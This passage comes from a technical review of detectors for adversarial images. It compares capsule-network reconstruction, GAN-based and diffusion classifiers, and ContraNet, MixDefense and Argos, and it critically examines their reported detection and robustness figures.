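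Frosst and colleagues argued that many of these undetected images are not really adversarial, because they look like the class the network assigned. They ran R-BIM on ten random SVHN images with a target of "0", and several of the results looked like zeros. On Fashion-MNIST, with trousers as the target, only the attacks on the capsule network produced anything like trousers; the attacks on the CNNs succeeded without doing so. No attack made the capsule network classify a shoe as trousers.

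The R-BIM images may have had no effective limit on how much they could change. In the BIM tests, this limit grew by 0.01 with each step, and R-BIM ran for 100 steps. If the same rule applied, the attack could have turned any pixel from black to white, so it isn't surprising that it sometimes produced an image that looks like a zero. The contrast with the CNNs is better evidence, because the attacks on them had the same limit.

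Qin and colleagues repeated the SVHN comparison with changes of at most 25/255. In a random sample of undetected attacks, many of those against the capsule network still looked like zeros, which rarely happened with the CNNs. Attacks on the capsule network also succeeded more often between classes that look alike. But the researchers judged the resemblance themselves and didn't count how many images showed it.

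### Deflected attacks and human judgements

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, had other people judge the resemblance. They call an attack "deflected" if the attacked image looks to a person like the target class. Yang and colleagues later made a similar argument for ContraNet under the name "self-defeat".

The 2020 network has extra capsules for the background, whose output always goes to the decoder, so the class capsule doesn't have to describe the whole picture. Its training also includes a "cycle-consistency" loss, a penalty when the classifier gives the reconstruction a different label from the input. The detector rejects an image if any of these is true:

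- The reconstruction from the winning capsule is too far from the input.
- Another capsule gives a closer reconstruction.
- The classifier gives the reconstruction a different label from the input.

The check on the reconstruction's label was the most effective against PGD at low false positive rates. Qin and colleagues noticed that the winning capsule's reconstruction of an attacked image was often blurry or closer to the original class than to the target. The decoder could evidently produce images of other classes, contrary to the simple argument for using the label, but the check could then detect the attack because the classifier's label for the reconstruction differed from its label for the input. The check depends on the extra training penalty, without which it rejected 33.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

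Their adaptive attack, CC-PGD, optimizes for a reconstruction that is close to the input and gets the target label. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, 28.9% of attacks fooled the classifier and passed the detector. For two earlier detectors under adaptive attack, the figures were 97.8% and 98.4%.

This comparison makes the detector look better than it was. Attacks on the earlier systems fooled the classifier almost every time, while CC-PGD reached its target label only 46.8% of the time. The detector caught 38% of those successful attacks. The rest of the protection came from the capsule classifier's own resistance to PGD. That much resistance is unusual in a network without adversarial training, so the attack may have been weak.

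For the human study, Qin and colleagues had five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each of 1,500 SVHN images, and counted images on which all five agreed. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255. People gave the target label to 69.7% of the undetected attacks that the researchers had built on a substitute network and transferred to the capsule network, compared with 14.3% for similar attacks on an ordinary CNN.

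The difference is large, but it applies to an attacker without access to the network's weights. An adaptive attacker would have that access, and fewer of the attacks built with it looked like the target class. The idea also worked less well on photographs. Qin and colleagues showed one selected CIFAR-10 example per class, with perturbations of up to 25/255, about three times the usual limit. They conceded that attacks on that dataset make the objects harder to identify but don't reliably resemble the target class.

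### Why pixel distance fails on photographs

Frosst and colleagues had already identified the main obstacle, which is that two CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images can have similar content and still be far apart in L2 distance, whereas on simple datasets images that are close usually show similar things. For example, raising every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat by 0.1 leaves the same cat visible but moves the image an L2 distance of 5.5, about three times as far as an attack that changes every value by 8/255.

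Backgrounds make this worse. Suppose an object fills a tenth of a 32-by-32 photograph and the decoder gets every pixel value wrong by 0.1, for a total error of 5.5. If a wrong label doubles the error on the object, the total rises only 14%, to 6.3. As with MagNet, ordinary variation between photographs can easily hide an increase of that size. Qin and colleagues (2019) also doubted that it makes sense to rebuild a whole ImageNet photograph from a description of one object in it.

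Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared pixel distance with a learned alternative. They trained a GAN whose generator G draws an image from a class label and a latent code z. Its discriminator estimates both the probability D(x) that an image is real and the probability p(c | x) that it belongs to each class c. For an image x with predicted class ĉ, they calculated

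generator score = min over z of ‖x − G(z, ĉ)‖²

discriminator score = log D(x) + log p(ĉ | x)

A high generator score or a low discriminator score suggests an attack. The table gives results for Carlini-Wagner attacks that were just strong enough to change the label and were made without knowledge of the detector. It measures detection by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates below 20%, which is 0.2 for a perfect detector and 0.02 for random guessing.

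| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN, an earlier GAN detector without labels | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Generator score | 0.152 | 0.025 |
| Discriminator score | 0.197 | 0.190 |

On CIFAR-10, the generator score was hardly better than guessing. The generator couldn't closely match even clean photographs, so this failure reflects a poor generator as well as a poor measure of distance. The discriminator score worked well and also reached 0.159 on a 200-class version of ImageNet with small images, but it doesn't involve rebuilding the image. Part of that score comes from a second classifier's prediction of the label, and an attack built for one network won't necessarily fool another.

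The discriminator could also select a replacement label. On CIFAR-10, this label was correct for 82% of the detected attacks, compared with 21% for Defense-GAN.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the discriminator together on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With no limit on the perturbation, they fooled both on every image, although this took larger perturbations and more steps than fooling the classifier alone. The formula they print for this attack would lower the discriminator's score and make detection more likely. This is probably a misprint, since the attack worked.

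### Scoring the image under every label

A system that can rebuild an image from one label can try every label and choose the one whose reconstruction is closest to the input. This turns the detector into a classifier, so the attacker has no separate classifier to fool. It also reduces the background problem, because a busy background raises the error for every label and has less effect on which label has the lowest error.

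Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, called their version analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained a separate variational autoencoder on each digit. To classify an image, ABS tries 8,000 random latent codes for each digit, improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, and scores the result:

score for class c = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty for unusual z ]

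The class with the highest score becomes the label. If the search is exact, this design guarantees some robustness. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the closest image of the correct digit is at distance d₁ from the input and the closest image of any other digit is at distance d₂. A perturbation of L2 size ε can raise d₁ and lower d₂ by at most ε each, so the label can't change unless ε is at least (d₂ − d₁)/2. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on MNIST.

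They ran many attacks, including one designed for ABS, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed.

| Model | L2 up to 1.5 | L∞ up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS with one-bit rounding | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS did well against L2 attacks and badly against L∞ attacks, as might be expected from a score based on L2 distance. Rounding each pixel to black or white recovered most of the L∞ robustness, as it did for feature squeezing, but halved the robustness to L2 attacks. Many of the images that fooled ABS looked partway between the original digit and the wrong one. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that ABS's search blocks ordinary gradients, which might have given it an unfair advantage. In a first trial on CIFAR-10, ABS was only 54% accurate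 on unattacked images.

### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models are much better than these autoencoders at representing photographs. A diffusion classifier adds random noise u to the image and asks how well the model can predict that noise when it is given each possible label. With û for the predicted noise and x(t) for the image at noise level t,

error(y) = average over u and t of w(t) · ‖û(x(t), t, y) − u‖²

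p(y | x) = exp(−error(y)) / Σₖ exp(−error(k))

where w(t) weights the noise levels and k runs over all the labels. The label with the lowest error wins. The noisy image still contains most of the background, so the model doesn't have to invent the whole picture from a label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the same procedure, and its title names another possible benefit, which is less reliance on cues that merely happen to accompany a label.

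In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested such a classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also tried a purification step that makes five small changes to the image, within 8/255 per value, to lower the model's error without using a label.

| Defence | Clean images | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
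| Adversarial training for L∞ | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Purification and the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Scoring every label was far more robust than earlier generative classifiers, two of which scored 0%. Against L∞ attacks, however, most of the combined defence's robustness came from adding the purification step. Chen and colleagues attacked the five-step version with approximate gradients because exact ones needed too much memory. With a single step, exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same result (69.5% and 69.9%). This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the approximation is good enough for five steps, and attacks with better gradients have sharply lowered the scores of other diffusion purifiers.

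They also calculated that an ideal diffusion model would have 100% robust accuracy, but they fitted this model to the test images as well as the training images. It can therefore compare an attacked image with its clean original, which no real defence could do.

Several of the same researchers later proved a weaker form of robustness in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024). They classified many noisy copies of each image and took the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change it. On CIFAR-10, they certified correct labels for 82.2% of images at an L2 distance of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. A stronger attack can't overturn these results, but even 0.75 is less than half the L2 distance produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255.

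The amount of computation grows with the number of possible labels. At 100 noise levels, a basic diffusion classifier runs the network 1,000 times for an image with ten possible labels and 100,000 times for an image with 1,000. The 2023 paper modified the network to predict the noise for all labels at once. The 2024 paper used the same noise for every label and dropped unlikely labels early, which reduced the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

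Other papers use existing image generators or add adversarial training. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) turned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, into a classifier without further training. It reports 79.5% accuracy under an L∞ AutoAttack, compared with 10.1% for JEM. However, AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines adversarial training with an energy-based model, which scores images and labels together. It reports 68.8% robust accuracy and 90.4% accuracy on clean images, but notes that training on complex images remains difficult.

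*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) uses less computation by training a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features, without scoring each label or using adversarial training. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found that such a classifier's robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the model's randomness.

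Huang and colleagues also report that testing diffusion classifiers on all of ImageNet still takes too much computation to be practical. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation for each image, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. Its leading entries all use adversarial training, and the best recent ones use diffusion models to generate extra training images.

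## How ContraNet regenerates an image and judges the mismatch

DARCCC decodes an image from vectors inside the classifier, so it needs a classifier built for the purpose. It then compares that image with the input pixel by pixel, but pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two photographs are. ContraNet, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2022, works alongside an ordinary classifier. It uses a separate network to describe the input's colour and texture, and it compares the input with the regenerated image mainly by learned features.

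Their main example is a traffic sign that bans vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. A small perturbation makes the classifier read it as an 80 km/h speed limit. Both signs are white discs with a red rim, and they differ only in whether the middle shows a truck or a number. If x is the input, attacked or not, ContraNet handles it in four steps:

1. The classifier C labels the image: y = C(x), here "speed limit 80 km/h".
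2. An encoder E reduces the image to a short list of numbers, z = E(x), which describes low-level features such as colour and texture.
3. A generator G draws a new image, the synthesis, from this list and the label: x′ = G(E(x), y). It should keep the look of the original photograph but show "80" in place of the truck.
4. Three checks examine the synthesis, two of them by comparing it with the input. ContraNet rejects the input if any one of them fails.

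If nobody has attacked the sign and the classifier labels it correctly, the synthesis shows a truck again and the two images match. ContraNet therefore detects wrong labels rather than perturbations. It also rejects some clean images that the classifier mislabels, and it has no mismatch to detect when an attacked image keeps its correct label.

### Why the generator might ignore the label

Because training images come with correct labels, the generator can do well in training while ignoring the label if z holds enough information to rebuild each image. It would then redraw the truck whatever the classifier had predicted, and the detector would find no mismatch. If z holds too little, the generator rebuilds clean images badly and the detector raises false alarms. Ideally, z would capture the picture's appearance without identifying the object in it.

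The encoder shrinks a 32-by-32 colour image from 3,072 values to 80 numbers. Those 80 numbers can still easily encode which of 43 traffic signs the image shows, so compression alone doesn't make the generator use the label.

Yang and colleagues also penalise z for departing from a standard normal distribution. In the usual form of this penalty, the encoder gives each number in z a mean m and a variance v, and the generator receives a random draw. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

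KL = ½ Σⱼ (vⱼ + mⱼ² − 1 − log vⱼ)

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, but then z is pure noise and carries no information about the image. To pass information on, the encoder has to move the means or shrink the variances. Moving one mean to 2 adds 2.0 to the penalty, and shrinking one variance to 0.01 adds about 1.8. The label adds nothing, so training favours leaving out of z whatever the label already supplies. Yang and colleagues say the penalty is meant to make z "representative enough", but its effect on what z leaves out may matter more for detection.

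### Giving the label more influence

A simple conditional generator receives the label only at its first layer, and later layers can learn to disregard it. ContraNet's generator uses conditional batch normalisation, which brings the label in repeatedly. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each internal feature h to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In the conditional version, the scale and shift depend on the label:

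h → a(y) · (h − mean) / (standard deviation) + b(y)

Suppose one feature controls curved dark strokes in the middle of the sign. The "80 km/h" label might scale that feature by 1.5 and the truck-ban label by 0.1, so the same z would produce strokes under the "80 km/h" label and almost none under the truck-ban label.

The discriminator that trains the generator also uses the label. It has a projection layer, which adds a term for how well the image fits:

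D(x, y) = s(f(x)) + e(y) · f(x)

Here f(x) is a list of features from the image, s turns them into a general realism score, and e(y) is a learned vector for the label. A realistic truck sign should get a lower score with the label "80 km/h" than with its own label, which pushes the generator toward images that fit the label.

Yang and colleagues also had to keep the synthesized image close to the input when the label is right. They split z into slices and send them to successive blocks of the generator, so information about colour and texture directly reaches the layers that generate fine detail. This improves the reconstruction, but it also means z can override the label at more points.

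None of these measures fully solves the problem. If the label always matches the picture in training, a generator can still get a high score from the discriminator by inferring the class from z instead of using the label. The only remedy that gives the generator wrong labels is an auxiliary discriminator, A, which scores the difference between the input x and the synthesis. Let x′(y) and x′(w) be the syntheses made with the right label y and a wrong label w. Yang and colleagues train A to give x − x′(y) a high score and x − x′(w) a low one. If the generator works well, the first difference is faint and the second contains the outline of a truck and a number.

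### The losses and the three training stages

The discriminators use the hinge loss, which stops rewarding a score once it is far enough on the correct side. For example, max(0, 1 − score) is 0.8 for a score of 0.2 and zero for any score of 1 or more. The encoder and generator minimise

L(E, G) = KL + ‖x − x′(y)‖₂ + [1 − SSIM(x, x′(y))] + max(0, 1 − D(x′(y), y))

while the two discriminators minimise

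L(D) = max(0, 1 − D(x, y)) + max(0, 1 + D(x′(y), y))

L(A) = max(0, 1 − A(x − x′(y), y)) + max(0, 1 + A(x − x′(w), y))

Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how alike two images are and is 1 for identical images. The loss term that Yang and colleagues write as SSIM must stand for something like 1 − SSIM, because a loss has to fall as the images become more alike.

Training has three stages:

1. Train E, G and D together with correct labels only. Then freeze E and G and train A. Finally, freeze A and continue training the other three, with L(A) added to the loss of E and G.
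2. Freeze E and G, and train the check that rates the realism of a synthesis.
3. Train the check that compares learned features, using photographs and their syntheses.

The loss for A falls when A can easily distinguish right-label differences from wrong-label ones, so E and G learn to make the two more distinct. By contrast, a generator is normally trained to fool its discriminator. Yang and colleagues add A late because training is easier once the generator can already draw recognisable images.

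The laboratory's published code, cure-lab's *ContraNet*, marks A and the fine-tuning that follows it as optional. If a user skips them, the generator is trained only on correct labels. Its output for a truck's colours and the label "80 km/h" then depends on how well it generalises to a combination that wasn't in its training. Detection doesn't require a good picture of an 80 km/h sign, though, because a smudge would also fail to match the truck.

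### Evidence that the synthesis follows the label

Yang and colleagues show that changing the label changes the sign the generator draws, and include similar pictures for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The pictures are convincing for signs, which have standard designs. Yang and colleagues don't report how often an independent classifier assigns a generated image the label used to produce it, which would have been a simple way to measure the effect.

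In their earlier paper, *MixDefense*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2021) altered photographs of stop signs to try to make the synthesis resemble the photograph despite a wrong label. They used FGSM with budgets of up to 0.1. In a second test, they changed each number in z directly by up to 0.3, which a real attacker couldn't do. In the examples shown, the synthesis still followed the label.

FGSM takes only one step, so it searches much less thoroughly than a PGD attack would have. The second test was also fairly mild, because the KL penalty keeps the numbers in z at a typical size of about 1, and a change of 0.3 leaves z fairly close to where it started. The tests are some evidence that a small accidental change wouldn't break the link, but little evidence that a determined attacker couldn't.

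### Comparing learned features

The first of the three checks, the deep metric model, replaces the pixel distance used by DARCCC. It contains two feature networks, F_real for input photographs and F_syn for syntheses, because even a good synthesis differs slightly from a photograph. Yang and colleagues train these networks to give similar features to images of the same class and different features to images of different classes. A small classifier then takes both sets of features, 2,560 numbers in all, and estimates whether the images match. It learns from two kinds of pair:

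match: F_real(x) with F_syn(x′(y))

mismatch: F_real(x) with F_syn(x′(w))

Its loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. For a matching pair, the loss is 0.11 if it gives a 90% chance of matching and 2.3 if it gives a 10% chance.

Comparing learned features helps on photographs, where pixel distance failed, because the synthesized image can then get much of the background wrong without causing a false alarm.

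However, a network that groups images by class is almost a second classifier. If an attack fools C but not F_real, the attacked sign still has the features of a truck ban, which won't match a synthesized 80 km/h sign. A much simpler detector could pair C with a second classifier and reject any image that the two classify differently. Yang and colleagues didn't compare ContraNet with such a detector, so it's unclear how much of its success comes from regenerating the image.

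Two of ContraNet's inventors later helped build a detector that doesn't regenerate the image. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this detector, which compares an image with altered copies of itself, called neighbours. It uses a network trained by self-supervision, meaning without human labels, and checks whether the neighbours get consistent labels and similar features.

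### Structural similarity

The second check is SSIM, a fixed formula with no training. It compares matching small windows of two images and averages the results. For windows a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ(a, b),

SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁) / (μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)] · [(2σ(a, b) + c₂) / (σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

The first factor compares average brightness. The second compares contrast and pattern, and is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by a number close to zero.

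Changes of the same L2 size can give very different SSIM values. The table gives the SSIM between a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 and the same window after each of four changes. The L2 column assumes the same change across a whole 32-by-32 colour image.

| Change | L2 distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.98 |
| Every value moved up or down by 0.1 at random | 5.5 | 0.68 |
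| Every value moved up or down by 8/255 at random | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| Every value moved up or down by 0.2 at random | 11.1 | 0.34 |

Random changes lower SSIM much more than uniform brightening of the same L2 size, which barely lowers it because the image's pattern stays intact. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, noise has little effect on SSIM. ContraNet compares the input with an image synthesized from only 80 numbers, and the detail lost from an ordinary photograph could easily lower SSIM by more than 0.04. SSIM should therefore be useful mainly against large perturbations.

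### Rating the synthesis by itself

The third check is another discriminator, R, which looks only at the synthesis and rates how realistic it is. With the right label, the generator rebuilds an ordinary photograph. With a wrong one, it has to combine features of one class with the content of another, and Yang and colleagues expect the result to look worse. They train R to give right-label syntheses a high score and wrong-label syntheses a low one:

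L(R) = max(0, 1 − R(x′(y), y)) + max(0, 1 + R(x′(w), y))

As printed, this loss gives R the correct label in both terms, although a deployed detector wouldn't know it. Yang and colleagues write elsewhere that R receives only the synthesis, so R may not use the label in practice. If it did, it could learn to spot a mismatch between the synthesis and the correct label, which wouldn't help with new images.

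R doesn't receive the input's pixels, so an attacker can affect its score only through the label and the 80 numbers in z. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes R hard to manipulate with a subtle perturbation. The realism check also assumes that a wrong label will produce an unrealistic image, which is slightly at odds with the rest of the design. If the generator gets better at drawing a convincing 80 km/h sign from a photograph of a truck-ban sign, R has less to detect. The mismatch would then be easier to detect by comparing features, so the two checks partly compensate for each other.

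Any one of the checks can reject an image, so their false alarms add up. If each check independently rejected 5% of clean images, together they would reject 14%. To keep the total near 5%, at least some of the thresholds have to be much more lenient.

### Which check works at which perturbation size

Yang and colleagues tested the checks separately on CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks with L∞ budgets up to 0.5. They allowed a false positive rate of 5% to 8%.

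| Check | Most useful range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep metric model | below 0.1 | over 90% detected by this check alone from 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Realism of the synthesis | 0.1 to 0.2 | fills the gap between the other two |
| SSIM | 0.2 and above | detection reaches 40% at 0.2 and 80% at 0.5, with 8% false positives |

The deep metric model's performance drops sharply when perturbations exceed 0.1. Yang and colleagues explain that perturbations this large visibly damage the picture and that the model saw no such images in training. There may also be less contradiction to find, since a very noisy photograph no longer clearly shows anything that could conflict with the label.

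SSIM measures the damage directly, so it improves as the deep metric model fails. At a false positive rate of 5%, it has almost no effect on clean or attacked images, so its threshold must be too lenient to reject much. Raising the overall limit to 8% allows a stricter threshold, and SSIM then helps considerably at the largest perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the realism check works best on medium-sized perturbations, but it may be because they distort z enough to spoil the synthesis.

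At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, the deep metric model provides nearly all the detection against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The other two checks become useful at 0.1 and above, more than three times the usual budget, where people would often notice the damage. A budget of 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey. The extra checks could still matter against an attacker who targets the deep metric model, and Yang and colleagues value the realism check mainly for that reason.

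### Attack images in the training data

Yang and colleagues present ContraNet as a detector that doesn't depend on the type of attack, and write in an appendix to the extended version of their paper that it "makes no assumptions about the attack methods". The encoder, generator and realism check fit this description because they learn from clean images and labels. SSIM fits it too, since it doesn't learn at all. The deep metric model doesn't fit it, because Yang and colleagues added PGD images to its training set to make it more robust.

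The deep metric model, which is responsible for most detection at ordinary budgets, was trained on PGD images, and the test of the separate checks also used PGD. The figure of over 90% therefore measures detection of a kind of attack the model had trained on. Making PGD images also requires attacking a classifier, presumably the one that ContraNet protects, so the detector may not transfer to a new classifier as easily as a method trained only on clean data.

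ContraNet seems useful against attacks other than PGD, even though its deep metric model was trained on PGD images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 92.5% of L∞ Carlini-Wagner images, almost exactly its rate for PGD, although Yang and colleagues mention no Carlini-Wagner images in training. But both attacks targeted the same classifier, and both may leave traces that a network can learn from PGD examples. Yang and colleagues don't report retraining the deep metric model without the PGD images, which would have measured how much those images contributed.

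### The 2021 version, MixDefense

ContraNet first appeared in *MixDefense* as the second of two layers, where it dealt with small perturbations. The first layer looked for large ones before the classifier ran. For each pixel, it measured how far the red, green and blue values departed from their average, filtered the result to bring out noise, and made a histogram. Most values from a clean photograph fall near zero, giving the histogram one tall peak. A perturbation spreads the values over more bins and flattens it. The score is the variance of the bin counts, where Hᵢ is the count in bin i, H̄ is the average count and L is the number of bins:

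noise score = (1/L) Σᵢ (Hᵢ − H̄)²

A low score suggests an attack. Yang and colleagues set the threshold with random noise instead of adversarial images. On test sets that were half clean and half attacked, the layer was at least 97% accurate for perturbations above 0.07, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. (Their text attaches this figure to the L2 norm, but its scale fits L∞.)

The second layer already had the encoder, conditional batch normalisation and projection discriminator. It made its decision with a single feature network M, trained on triplets of a clean photograph, its right-label synthesis and a wrong-label synthesis:

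triplet loss = max(0, d(M(x), M(x′(y))) − d(M(x), M(x′(w))) + margin)

Here d is the distance between two sets of features. With a margin of 1, a right-label distance of 0.4 and a wrong-label distance of 0.9, the loss is 0.5. If the right-label distance stays at 0.4, the loss is zero once the wrong-label distance is at least 1.4. The detector rejects an image if the distance between its features and those of its synthesis exceeds a threshold.

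| | MixDefense, 2021 | ContraNet, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise filter | yes | no |
| GAN loss | logarithmic | hinge |
| Auxiliary discriminator | no | yes |
| Feature networks | one, shared | two, for photographs and syntheses |
| Final checks | learned distance | learned comparison, SSIM, realism |
| Attack images in training | none | PGD, for the learned comparison |

The 2021 results offer some evidence that ContraNet can work without training on attack images. Trained only on clean data, the second layer alone was at least 85% accurate against small L∞ perturbations. The test sets were again half clean, and accuracy counts both false alarms and missed attacks as errors, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the later detection rates.

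The two papers also give different reasons to expect the detector to resist attackers who know its design. *MixDefense* relies on argmax, the step that picks the classifier's top label. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the top label the same, so argmax has no useful gradient. Yang and colleagues concluded that an attacker therefore couldn't optimise against the whole system at once.

This argument fails for targeted attacks. An attacker who wants the label "80 km/h" can give that label directly to the generator, so the attack doesn't need a gradient through argmax. The encoder, generator and feature network are all differentiable with respect to the image, so the attacker can combine their gradients with the classifier's. The 2022 paper includes attacks of this kind. It argues that the contradiction itself still protects the detector, because an image can match its synthesis only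 by coming to look like the target class.

### Whether ContraNet was the first of its kind

In January 2022, Yang and colleagues posted the ContraNet paper, which they called the first work, to the best of their knowledge, to detect adversarial images by their "intrinsic property" in image space. They meant the contradiction between what an image shows and the label the classifier gives it. Frosst and colleagues had already used this contradiction in DARCCC in 2018. Neither *MixDefense* nor the ContraNet paper cites DARCCC or the capsule papers that followed it.

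Others had similar ideas at almost the same time. Wang and colleagues posted their class-conditional GAN detector in May 2021, a month after *MixDefense*. Kiani, Awan and colleagues (2021) introduced Argos in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image*, and describe it more cautiously as "among the first" to use the contradiction.

Argos keeps some of the original pixels instead of compressing the input into a list like z. It fills in the rest with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and the label. For a 32-by-32 image, it redraws rows 9 to 16 in one copy, rows 17 to 24 in a second and rows 25 to 32 in a third, then combines the redrawn rows in a fourth. When the label is wrong, the copies tend to show a mixture of two signs. Keeping real pixels makes a clean image easier to reproduce, but the test might miss an object outside the redrawn rows.

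Like ContraNet, Argos needs several scores. It compares the classifier's features and probabilities for the original and redrawn images, and measures how probable the image and its features are. Kiani and colleagues found that no single score worked well against every attack. The image's own probability helped against PGD but not against DeepFool, which makes smaller changes. They trained part of the detector on PGD and DeepFool images, so the qualification about ContraNet also applies to Argos, although they claim that it needs no prior knowledge of the attack.

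ContraNet's stronger claim to novelty is how it compares the images. Frosst et al. and Qin et al. had acknowledged that L2 distance limited their detectors on more complex images. ContraNet replaced it with a learned comparison and used an encoder separate from the classifier. These changes let Yang et al. apply the idea to photographs without redesigning the classifier.

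## The approaches compared when the attacker does not know the detector

In the ContraNet paper, Yang and colleagues compared regeneration (ContraNet), reconstruction (MagNet), feature squeezing and two newer methods. They ran untargeted PGD, BIM, EAD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which took no account of any detector, against classifiers for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. They then measured how well each method protected the classifiers at a false positive rate of 5%.

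Trapdoor, one of the newer methods, retrains the classifier with hidden patterns that attract gradient attacks, then rejects images whose internal activations resemble those patterns. It worked much better against PGD and BIM than against Carlini-Wagner and EAD, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier and tend to miss the hidden patterns.

The other, Rectified Rejection, gives an adversarially trained classifier an extra branch that estimates the classifier's confidence in the true label, and rejects images with a low estimate. Yang and colleagues attribute its weak results against the Carlini-Wagner and EAD attacks to its training, which covered only attacks like PGD.

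These are the robust accuracies in percent, with "CW" for Carlini-Wagner:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW | GTSRB, PGD | GTSRB, CW | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraNet | 90.6 | 89.5 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| MagNet | 74.1 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 96.4 | 100 | 95.7 |
| Feature squeezing | 63.6 | 50.8 | 91.5 | 41.6 | 96.7 | 17.5 |
| Trapdoor | 58.6 | 25.4 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 99.9 | 82.7 |
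| Rectified Rejection | 57.2 | 11.6 | 75.9 | 15.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |

With BIM and EAD included, ContraNet came first or tied for first in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack. It was also the most consistent. On CIFAR-10 its robust accuracy stayed between 86.6% and 91.5%, while MagNet's ranged from 61.4% to 82.8% and feature squeezing's from 48.3% to 63.6%. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument in *MixDefense* that the contradiction between image and label becomes more evident as the perturbation gets smaller.

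ContraNet had an advantage over MagNet and feature squeezing because its training included PGD images, while theirs used only clean ones. Training on PGD images can make a large difference. *BEYOND*, the 2024 paper on the detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself, reports that an earlier detector, LNG, had an AUC of 91% under PGD on CIFAR-10 when its training included PGD images and 63% when it had trained only on Carlini-Wagner images. ContraNet's similar results across attacks suggest that it depends less on such training.

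### What the detectors cost on clean images

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.5% without a detector. It fell to 92.0% with ContraNet, 91.4% with feature squeezing and 88.3% with MagNet. Trapdoor scored 80.2% and Rectified Rejection 82.7%, but each needs its own classifier.

Feature squeezing was therefore nearly level with ContraNet on clean images, and it needs much less computation. One run of the classifier takes 0.27 billion operations, so classifying three squeezed copies adds about 0.8 billion, compared with 4.65 billion for ContraNet.

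MagNet's figure is lower than rejecting 5% of the images can explain, since that would reduce accuracy by at most five percentage points, to 90.5%. Either MagNet's reformer changed some correct labels, or its detectors together rejected more than 5% of clean images. If the detectors rejected more than 5%, MagNet's detection rates are too high for a fair comparison.

ContraNet's clean accuracy also limits how many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes it can have caught. Let c be the percentage of clean images that are correctly labelled but rejected, and m the percentage that are mislabelled and rejected. Then

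c − m = 95.5 − 92.0 = 3.5 and c + m ≤ 5

so m is at most about 0.75. The classifier mislabels 4.5% of clean images, which means that ContraNet rejected no more than about one in six of them, compared with over 90% of the images attacked with PGD.

ContraNet is supposed to detect wrong labels whatever their cause, but there are possible explanations for this difference. A photograph that a good classifier gets wrong may be blurred or look a little like the wrong class, which leaves less contradiction to find. But the deep metric model may also have learned to recognise traces of an attack.

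Yang and colleagues show some of ContraNet's mistakes. The clean images it wrongly rejected are hard even for people to recognise, and many of the Carlini-Wagner images it missed look somewhat like the wrong class. They don't say how common such cases are.

### Why MagNet and feature squeezing change places

On traffic signs, feature squeezing did far better than MagNet under PGD (91.5% vs. 47.5%) but far worse under Carlini-Wagner (41.6% vs. 96.4%). Feature squeezing also did better under BIM, and MagNet did better under EAD. The attack settings probably explain much of why the ranking changes.

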